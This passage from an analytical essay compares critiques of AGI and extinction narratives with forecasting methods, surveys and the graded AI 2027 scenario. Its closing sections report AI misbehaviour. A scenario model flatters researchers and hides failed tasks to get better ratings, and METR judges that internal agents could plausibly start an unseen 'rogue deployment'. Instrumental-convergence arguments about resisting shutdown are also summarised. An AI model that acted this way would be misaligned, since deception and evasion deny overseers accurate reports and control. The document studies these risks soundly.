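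Readers can also apply these questions to optimistic texts. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who invests in technology, cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, expects an "intelligence takeoff" and calls AI a universal problem solver. He writes that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". His manifesto does as badly on most of the questions as the papers about extinction, though he writes a good deal about markets and energy.

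The checklist therefore identifies a way of writing about AI that enthusiasts and pessimists share. An editor can use it to ask an author for missing definitions or reasons. It is less useful for deciding whether a danger is real, because none of its questions are about how existing AI systems have behaved in tests.

### From weak arguments to an implausible future

David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" means "problems that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the real troubles of the present. Applied to AI, it suggests that people who fear an all-powerful machine are also flattering the technology by assuming it will work extremely well.

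Bareis and colleagues begin by saying that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, and end by saying that the futures are not plausible. Their method cannot provide enough evidence for that conclusion. They mainly examine how other people argue, but a claim can be true even if the arguments for it are weak or the people making it have suspect motives.

Bareis and colleagues could reply that bad arguments do count against a claim when many people have looked hard for good ones. The weakness of the 81 papers would be a reason for doubt if they contained the best case anyone had made, but the search was not designed to find that case. It left out preprints, which are posted online before peer review and contain much of AI researchers' work, and companies' own reports on tests of their models. It therefore missed a large part of the experimental research on existing systems.

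*AI Going Rogue?* (2025) reviews articles from peer-reviewed journals in two databases. The reviewers knew that most of the debate takes place outside such journals and saw this as a reason to be selective. They expected the journals to insist on good arguments, but what they found was "somewhat disconcerting". If these journals publish weak arguments, searching them is not a reliable way to find strong ones. The selection rules would also have excluded the review itself when it was posted as a preprint in September 2025.

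Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases do not cover all publications or, it seems, all scientific views in the field. They note that critics of the existential-risk debate "seem to publish elsewhere". Many technical researchers who take the risk seriously also publish outside these databases. The search also ended before the cyberattacks of 2026. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that more experts warned of serious security risks after those attacks.

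Other reviewers have avoided the problem by claiming less. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks in the academic literature into 13 categories and states that it does not evaluate their plausibility. The findings of Bareis and colleagues are credible when limited in a similar way. They show that many peer-reviewed papers written before the autumn of 2024 defined AGI poorly and paid little attention to economics and politics. A notice from the University of Fribourg, Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), introduced the review with the words "Let's ask science", but the review examined how scholars write about the danger, which does not settle whether AI could escape control.

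### Andreessen and Vance

Bareis and colleagues also name people who have brought these warnings into politics, including Elon Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later became an ally of President Trump. They write that the close ties between the investor Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking. They give no source for this claim, and it contradicts what Andreessen and Vance have said in public.

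In June 2023, Andreessen (2023) published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he dismissed the idea of killer software that decides to murder the human race as something from the movies. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In his manifesto that October, he went further and described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that had gone on for six decades under various names. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) quotes the passage, in which the first name listed is "existential risk".

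At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Bareis and colleagues may have meant that both men encourage people to expect extremely powerful AI. Andreessen does, but he also opposes the existential-risk agenda. The mistake affects the last group of questions on the checklist, though not what the review says about the 81 papers. A reader who asks who gains from warnings of extinction would look for the wrong motive in Andreessen's case, because he has an interest in AI but uses his influence to argue against the warnings.

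### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, treat Andreessen as an opponent of the existential-risk camp. Like Barkett, they study sociotechnical imaginaries, and they compare one text from each of three groups. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents people who warn of existential risk, and Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, who want to develop technology as fast as possible. The third text, *Research Philosophy* (2022), comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members study the harm that AI does now, especially to disadvantaged people. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the three on four dimensions:

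| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision of the future** | Extinction, unless people stop or strictly control superintelligence | Growing abundance for everyone | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| **Society and values** | Safety and survival come first; whoever controls superintelligence gains only briefly | Entrepreneurs and engineers bring progress; regulators get in the way | Communities should share power and resources that elites now hold |
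| **Science and technology** | Capable of great progress, but also of escaping human direction | The answer to every material problem | Political tools, which people may refuse to build |
| **What people can do** | Agree internationally on an "off switch" | Leave development to free markets | Organise from below and change how research works |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global halt, Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless there is resistance from below.

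The word "unless" makes this conclusion doubtful, because MIRI would have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought the outcome was inevitable. Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides had the same form, and people acted on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev have better evidence that each text offers only one way to avoid catastrophe, which makes the range of possible policies look narrower than it is.

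The reading of DAIR is the least secure, because *Research Philosophy* is a statement about how to do research, and the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote from it describe what researchers ought to do and contain no predictions. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their comparison a snapshot and leave the question of how such ideas reach policymakers to later studies.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose a pragmatic kind of regulation, in which governments would record the harm and benefits that AI systems actually cause, test rules in pilot projects and revise them as they learn. Governments would treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the main objection, that some dangers may become visible only when it is too late. They answer that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and that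 most failures of AI so far have been observable and correctable. But they admit that people would have no second chance after permanently losing control of AI, and they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. Learning from accidents works only if smaller failures come before the fatal one and resemble it enough to teach people something. Comparing manifestos can't establish whether AI systems will fail in that way.

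### The apocalyptic plot

Other scholars have studied the plot of AI stories. In 2008 Robert Geraci compared the paradise that Moravec and Kurzweil promised with religious visions of the end of the world, and called the comparison "Apocalyptic AI". Beth Singler later studied "AI apocalypticism" and argued that such stories affect how people think of themselves now. Her work is among the 81 papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues.

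Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, builds on Geraci and describes a plot with six stages, which he finds in Jewish and Christian prophecy and again in stories about AI:

1. The present world is bad. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed.
2. A prophecy announces a great change. AI will free people from their mortal bodies.
3. A time of suffering follows, in which people lose their jobs and society is in turmoil.
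4. Humanity's survival is at stake because superintelligence may not share human values.
5. A saviour intervenes. AI researchers take this role by solving the problem of alignment, which means giving AI goals that are compatible with human interests.
6. The survivors enter a perfect world of abundance and endless digital life.

Thelot also compares a deceptive superintelligence with the Antichrist, who misleads people before his defeat.

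Religious language is easy to find in what people say about AI. Musk spoke in 2014 of "summoning a demon", and Andreessen opens his manifesto by saying he has come to bring "the good news". These examples come from opposite sides, which suggests that such images appeal to speakers and audiences in general, not only to people who fear extinction.

The whole plot is harder to find in any one author. The first, second and last stages come mainly from enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, while the fourth comes from people who warn against what the enthusiasts want to build. Thelot gets a closer match with the Book of Revelation by combining these two camps, which disagree. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story, paradise cannot arrive without the cataclysm. MIRI, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, does not consider the cataclysm necessary and wants governments to prevent it by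 halting development.

Thelot infers from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". But his own secular example of the plot's fifth stage, in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second, provides a counterexample. Astronomers who discovered a real asteroid on course for the Earth would have to tell much the same story, with a warning, a mortal danger and a rescue. True and false warnings can both follow this plot, so finding it in a warning does little to show whether the warning is true.

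Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, most from religious traditions. So many failures are a good reason to distrust people who calculate the end of the world from scripture. They are weaker evidence about human extinction in general, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. How much the record should count against warnings about AI depends on whether those warnings rest on similar reasoning.

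A shared plot can still explain why a story spreads easily. Audiences who know Revelation or disaster films will recognise the roles in a story about superintelligence and may accept its ending without asking what leads to it. The shared plot also raises a political question that would matter even if the forecasts were correct. Apocalyptic stories separate the saved from the lost, and Thelot asks who the machines would save, given that a small group of wealthy, mostly Western men imagined them. He points out that existing systems already misidentify black and brown faces and exclude disabled job applicants.

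To dismiss the warnings themselves, Thelot would have to address their reasoning. The texts he cites include Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. The argument makes assumptions about how advanced AI systems will pursue goals and whether people could correct those systems. Thelot says Yudkowsky's writing echoes old religious themes, but he does not say which of these assumptions is wrong.

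## The opposing view: AGI futures as claims that may come true

People who forecast AI treat a prediction of AGI or catastrophe as a claim that will turn out true or false, whatever it reveals about the person who made it. They accept that nobody can be certain now, but they express the uncertainty as a probability. Someone who gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 holds a different belief from someone who gives it 3 per cent, and may have reason to act differently.

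### Scores, revisions and motives

Anyone can score a forecast that names a date and a clear outcome. The rule for scoring weather forecasts, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, works for AI too. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 per cent. If AI solves one by then, the 81 per cent forecast scores 0.04 and the 30 per cent forecast scores 0.49, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.66 and 0.09. One result could be luck, so a forecaster needs many such questions to build a record.

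Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a small record of this kind, in which participants predicted how well AI systems would do on five tests related to AI research. The median forecast was mostly accurate. Half of the participants expected machines to match people at nearly everything by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 per cent. An interpreter might wonder what attracts people to such views, but holding them did not prevent good forecasts for the following year. These results do not show whether the same people can forecast fifteen years ahead.

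Forecasters can also revise a scenario when events depart from it, as *AI 2027*'s lead author did when he moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

A forecaster's motive does not affect whether the forecast comes true. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) reported a warning from inside a leading AI company. Listeners may be right to suspect the researcher of advertising the company's products, but that motive would not be evidence about how advanced AI would behave.

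### Four ways to estimate a date

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They do not present the paper as a systematic review. They mostly use AGI to mean a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They describe four main methods.

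Surveys collect the estimates of people who work on AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median date had been 2060. But for the "full automation of labor", the median date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year gap as an effect of how the question is framed.

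**Crowd forecasts and prediction markets** combine many people's estimates and reward accuracy with points or money. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platforms need a precise test of whether AGI has arrived, and Metaculus's tests are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Real-money markets also work poorly over long periods, because bettors must tie up their money until the question is settled.

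**Compute models** start from the computing power AGI might need. In the best-known model, Ajeya Cotra estimates how much computation a human brain performs and projects when developers could afford that much to train an AI. Her 2020 median date was about 2050, and later analyses with newer data put it around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more, and a modest change in one assumption can move the result by decades.

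**Trend extrapolation** projects measurements of existing systems into the future. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that AI agents complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a human professional. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR put it at nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025. At the same rate, it would reach a 40-hour working week after three more doublings, around September 2027. Sarma and colleagues thought that a recent acceleration, if it lasted, could bring this forward to late 2026 or early 2027. Researchers can test either forecast without agreeing on what AGI is.

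Forecasts from all four methods have moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues believe this agreement strengthens the evidence. It would be stronger if the methods were more independent. They also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so both groups may make the same mistakes.

### Gaps that forecasters admit

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived by any agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. People also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on an unprecedented event. In one tournament, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records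 still disagreed about the risks after months of structured discussion.

Trends can also mislead. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) give the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that technical progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Because he gave a date, we can now see that he was wrong, although his law sounded as scientific as Kurzweil's.

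Some of the measurements are also unreliable. Tests for AI models often become too easy within two years, and developers may train their models on the questions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential compute models.

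Sarma and colleagues therefore rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals, but predictions of particular years as weak ones. They advise governments to treat such dates as tentative and to prepare for several futures. Their position is more cautious than the companies' essays or the most confident warnings, and Grunwald's objections to false certainty apply less strongly to it.

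### What AI researchers expect and what worries them

Grace and colleagues also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Before the public event in the title, which was held at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, probably in part because worried people were more likely to come.

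*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent large survey, instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. It received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and a further 4 per cent named problems of alignment and control, which the survey counted separately. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). In response to another question, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

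O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they believe such questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, states that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about current perceptions of risk. Grunwald reads visions of the future in much the same way.

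The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is, and it only weakly supports the team's conclusion that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. The results of both surveys also depend on who chose to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, and about 4 per cent of them are in the final sample.

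Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. People could share this policy view while giving very different probabilities of disaster.

### Why experts disagree

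Individual estimates differ far more than the medians suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two estimates of "P(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. In the study's survey of AI experts, those who knew least about the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

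Forecasters might conclude that people worry more once they understand the arguments. But worried people may be more likely to read about AI safety in the first place. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people with no strong opinion and see how their estimates changed as they studied the arguments.

Fisher and Severini think the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is mainly philosophical. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and "skeptics", who do not. In their account, the two camps disagree on whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and how technical progress unfolds over the long term. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of extinction, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and calls himself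 "mildly depressed".

Sarma and colleagues agree that definitions and assumptions explain part of the disagreement. They also identify three questions on which evidence could change people's minds:

- Will more computing power and data be enough to reach AGI with present methods? The answer would be more likely to be yes if larger models handled new kinds of problems reliably.
- How fast will AGI change the economy once it exists? Electric power took decades to raise productivity in American factories, but software spreads much faster.
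- How fast will AI improve after it reaches human level? This depends largely on how much of AI research AI systems can do themselves.

The last question has become prominent inside the companies. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because it could automate AI research and so speed up its own development.

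Philosophical assumptions matter, because people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach different conclusions. But an assumption about technical progress also has observable consequences. Someone who expects progress to level off should be surprised if the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling.

### What interpretation leaves out

An interpreter can explain who promotes a vision of AGI, what it expresses and why it appeals to people. A government with only this explanation would still lack several things it needs for a decision:

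1. **Probability.** Without at least a rough range, ministers cannot compare the danger with the cost of preventing it.
2. **Timing.** If AGI arrives in 2030, a parliament will have to rely on the institutions it already has. If it arrives in 2060, there is time to train experts and build new ones.
3. **Severity.** A story about machines replacing people could be about lost jobs or about a permanent loss of control. Governments can compensate people for lost jobs.
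4. **Warning signs.** Sarma and colleagues suggest two. If AI systems completed software projects of several weeks on their own, or automated more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far away.
5. **Plans for the case that it happens.** Officials need to know in advance who would act and what they could do.

Grunwald can reply that he never offered interpretation as a complete guide, and that he reserves it for futures where prediction and scenarios fail. The list is a bigger problem for assessors who also advise on priorities. Bareis and colleagues, for example, tell policymakers they need not prioritise existential risk from AI. Such advice depends on how likely and severe the danger is, and on what could be done about it.

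### When a precaution pays

A simple example shows how much the probability has to change before a decision does. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the precaution would halve the probability of the catastrophe. If that probability is *p*, the precaution prevents an expected loss of

½ × *p* × 1,000 = 500*p*

The precaution is worth buying when 500*p* is greater than 1, so when *p* is above 0.2 per cent.

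| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss prevented | Is a precaution costing 1 worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | Yes |
| 1% | 5 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 1 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | No |

Suppose a government starts with an estimate of 5 per cent. Critics then show that the estimate relied on vague definitions and a dramatic story, and the government lowers it to 1 per cent. The critics were right, but the precaution is still worth five times its cost. The government would have a reason to save its money only if the critics could bring the estimate below 0.2 per cent.

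The lower estimate would change the decision about a more expensive measure. A precaution that cost 10 units and worked equally well would be worth buying at an estimate of 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent. Criticism of inflated estimates therefore matters more for costly proposals, such as a long halt to AI development, than for cheap ones.

The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If it lowered the probability by only a hundredth instead of a half, it would prevent an expected loss of 10*p*, and the threshold would rise from 0.2 per cent to 10 per cent. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that forecasts rarely show decision-makers how a particular action would change the outcome. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change under a different policy.

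### The dispute over false precision

Technology assessors can object that every number in this example is invented. Bareis and colleagues had already complained that such figures make speculation look objective. A researcher's 5 per cent for human extinction comes from personal judgement, but in a briefing for ministers it looks identical to an insurer's 5 per cent, which may come from thousands of house fires. On this view, an honest adviser should say that nobody knows and leave the number out.

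Numbers can also change meaning as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had made rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, the institute's report had presented this figure as a plain probability. After readers objected, the institute changed the text to match the question it had asked.

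Forecasters can accept these criticisms and still defend using estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody has access to an "objective" probability of an AI catastrophe, but maintains that experts' subjective estimates are useful for setting priorities. The government in the example must either buy the precaution or do without it, so if it refuses to estimate and does nothing, it makes the same choice as a government that puts the probability below 0.2 per cent. It may have another reason, such as doubt that the precaution would work, but then it can state that reason for others to examine.

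Ignorance does not by itself justify a very low probability, either. Suppose the government thinks there is a one in ten chance that the 5 per cent estimate is right, and that otherwise there is no danger. Its overall probability is then 0.1 × 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which is above the 0.2 per cent threshold. The government would have to be more than 96 per cent sure that there was no danger for its overall probability to fall below the threshold.

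Assessors can fairly reply that this last argument would work for any invented catastrophe. A government has to ask what supports each story. The assessors' checklist helps with this, especially when the critic also says how much the answers should change the estimate.

A range often reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, and it may be enough for a decision. If reasonable estimates run from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the cheap precaution is worth its cost throughout the range, so nobody has to settle on a figure. If they run from 0.01 to 5 per cent, the calculation is inconclusive, and the government might look for more evidence or for measures it could easily reverse.

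Sarma and colleagues partly agree with the assessors in advising planners not to debate precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. Grunwald rejected scenarios for the most extreme futures because no single policy could suit both paradise and the end of the world. A contingency plan avoids this problem because it only has to work in one scenario. But planners cannot prepare for everything, and when they call one scenario plausible and another far-fetched, they are roughly judging probability.

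Employees of AI companies have asked for preparation of this kind. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 of them wrote that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up AI, but that they saw a real risk of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to control the pace of AI development. Governments could decide later, with better evidence, whether to use them.

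## Whether AI has outgrown an early-stage method

Grunwald gives priority to interpretation only while people lack reliable knowledge of a technology's consequences. Nanotechnology met this criterion around 2000, when assessors had no products to study. AI as a whole no longer meets it, because people use AI every day and researchers test it constantly. But claims about superintelligence still do, since nobody has built one, so assessors have to apply the criterion to each claim separately.

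### A scenario with dates

Some forecasts of AGI can already be compared with events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards as it races its American rivals and a Chinese company to build AI that can speed up AI research. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from automating all of its coding to building a superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as described in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the other, development slows and things go better.

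Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and made a similar forecast before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander writes that the earlier forecast could almost pass for a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not making recommendations. They finished the bad ending first, then added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so the two endings do not represent equally likely futures. In a November 2025 note, they explained that the year in the title, 2027, had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later.

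In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story makes ten independent claims, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Each claim therefore needs to be graded separately, since one wrong detail does not refute the whole story and a few correct ones do not confirm its ending.

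### Grades for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first stretch of the story in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The AI Futures Project is the group that Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario. These were some of the main predictions:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents struggle to find many users | OpenAI released such an agent in July, and it did struggle |
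| Coding agents work more like employees and sometimes save hours or days | Broadly correct; one of them, Claude Code, was earning over 500 million dollars a year by September |
| AI solves 85 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5 per cent |
| The leading company has annual revenue of 18 billion dollars | OpenAI reached about 20 billion |
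| The leading company is worth 500 billion dollars in June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | The top American companies were within about two months of each other |
| The best AI is great at helping with AI research | It helped a good deal with coding, but less with other parts of research |

For the numerical predictions, the two graders estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. As a rough example, OpenAI was worth 300 billion dollars when the scenario came out in April 2025. Its valuation took about two months to reach 500 billion in the scenario and about six in reality, a third of the predicted pace. Across all categories, the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later noted that by July 2026 the figure looked more like 75 per cent.

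When the scenario appeared, the beginning of 2027 was 21 months away and the end was 33. Dividing both by the 65 per cent gives about 32 and 51 months, so the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so their own range was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the mean rises to 75 per cent. They also found an error in a graph in the original forecast. The measured length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of their model. Some of the correct predictions were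 also easy, and the graders admit that one was already true when they published it.

Authors who grade their own forecasts have an interest in the result. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, provides an outside check. It has a page for each prediction, which lists the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict. Neither the self-grading nor the tracker compares the scenario with a simple rival forecast, such as "each trend continues as before", so it is hard to know how much of the scenario's success came from its authors' particular view of AI.

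Still, readers can now check the first part of the scenario, which covers 2025, against what happened. Studying the hopes and fears behind the scenario may explain why it was written, but is no longer needed to make up for a lack of knowledge about that year.

### Revisions in both directions

By the end of 2025, AI Futures Project believed its earlier forecast had been too fast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) placed full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help researchers less before that point. The Irish Examiner reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence and noted that the forecast no longer included a guess about when AI might destroy humanity.

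According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" then moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates but added a new way of estimating them. The method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method subtracts 1 and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. An uplift of 1.5, for example, would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another.

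The largest change came in November. METR, which tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic, examining internal data on models, computing power and employees, and interviewing about 15 people. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

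On a multiplicative scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7 and calculate that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in the boldest version of their August forecast, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 per cent. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

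Forecasters who keep moving their dates can still be wrong, because each version has a date that later versions do not erase. The August 2026 model did badly on its first test, as the forecasters acknowledge. The more serious weakness of the November revision is that it relies heavily on one estimate. Lorica reports that METR's figure for the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI's share stayed at 80 per cent, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would mean that AI alone had made progress only 1.3 times as fast, which would be a much weaker reason to return to 2027. AP (2026) led its report with the central figure, that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier.

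Outsiders also cannot examine a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A measurement that other researchers cannot repeat is better than none, but a parliament would have to take it partly on trust.

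The scenario also predicted that in 2026 the leading company would have annual revenue of 55 billion dollars and a valuation of 2.5 trillion dollars. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author wrote that revenue was ahead of the prediction and valuation was about on track.

### What AI can do in research

OpenAI's published figures show that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. The agents' performance remains uneven, hence the phrase "jagged frontier" in the full title of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figure covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over, so it does not show what share of all research AI could do.

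In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about the 80-year-old unit distance problem in geometry, according to OpenAI's *Milestone*.

This is hard to reconcile with Grunwald's view, in the interview with Frigo, that AI can only extend patterns in old data. If every proof extends patterns because it starts from known axioms and methods, then so do the proofs of human mathematicians.

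However, computers can check a proof step by step, which they can't do for most work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* examines how much this difference matters in software engineering. On programming tasks with results that are cheap and easy to verify, AI could handle work about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tests, while the author had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it could handle work only a half to a third as long as on the standard tests.

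Suppose a system can complete half of the standard tasks that take a person one working week. By these ratios, it could manage jobs of about 20 weeks if they were easy to check, but only jobs of about two days from a company's ordinary workload. Someone who says that AI can do "a week's work" therefore has to say which kind of work. The scenario's forecast was that AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026. Whether that forecast proves correct also depends on which tasks the testers choose.

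### Behaviour that operators did not intend

Stories of AI catastrophe usually include a machine that does something its operators did not want. In the scenario, mild cases of this appear in late 2025. In the passages that the AI Futures Project later graded, OpenBrain's model often tells researchers what they want to hear. In a few staged demonstrations, it also hides evidence that it failed at a task, to get better ratings.

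In the same passages, the graders predicted that everyday use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. They named a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and the graders could not say how far the Grok case counted against it, because users' prompts and the chatbot's own behaviour had both contributed.

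METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study a more serious danger inside these companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

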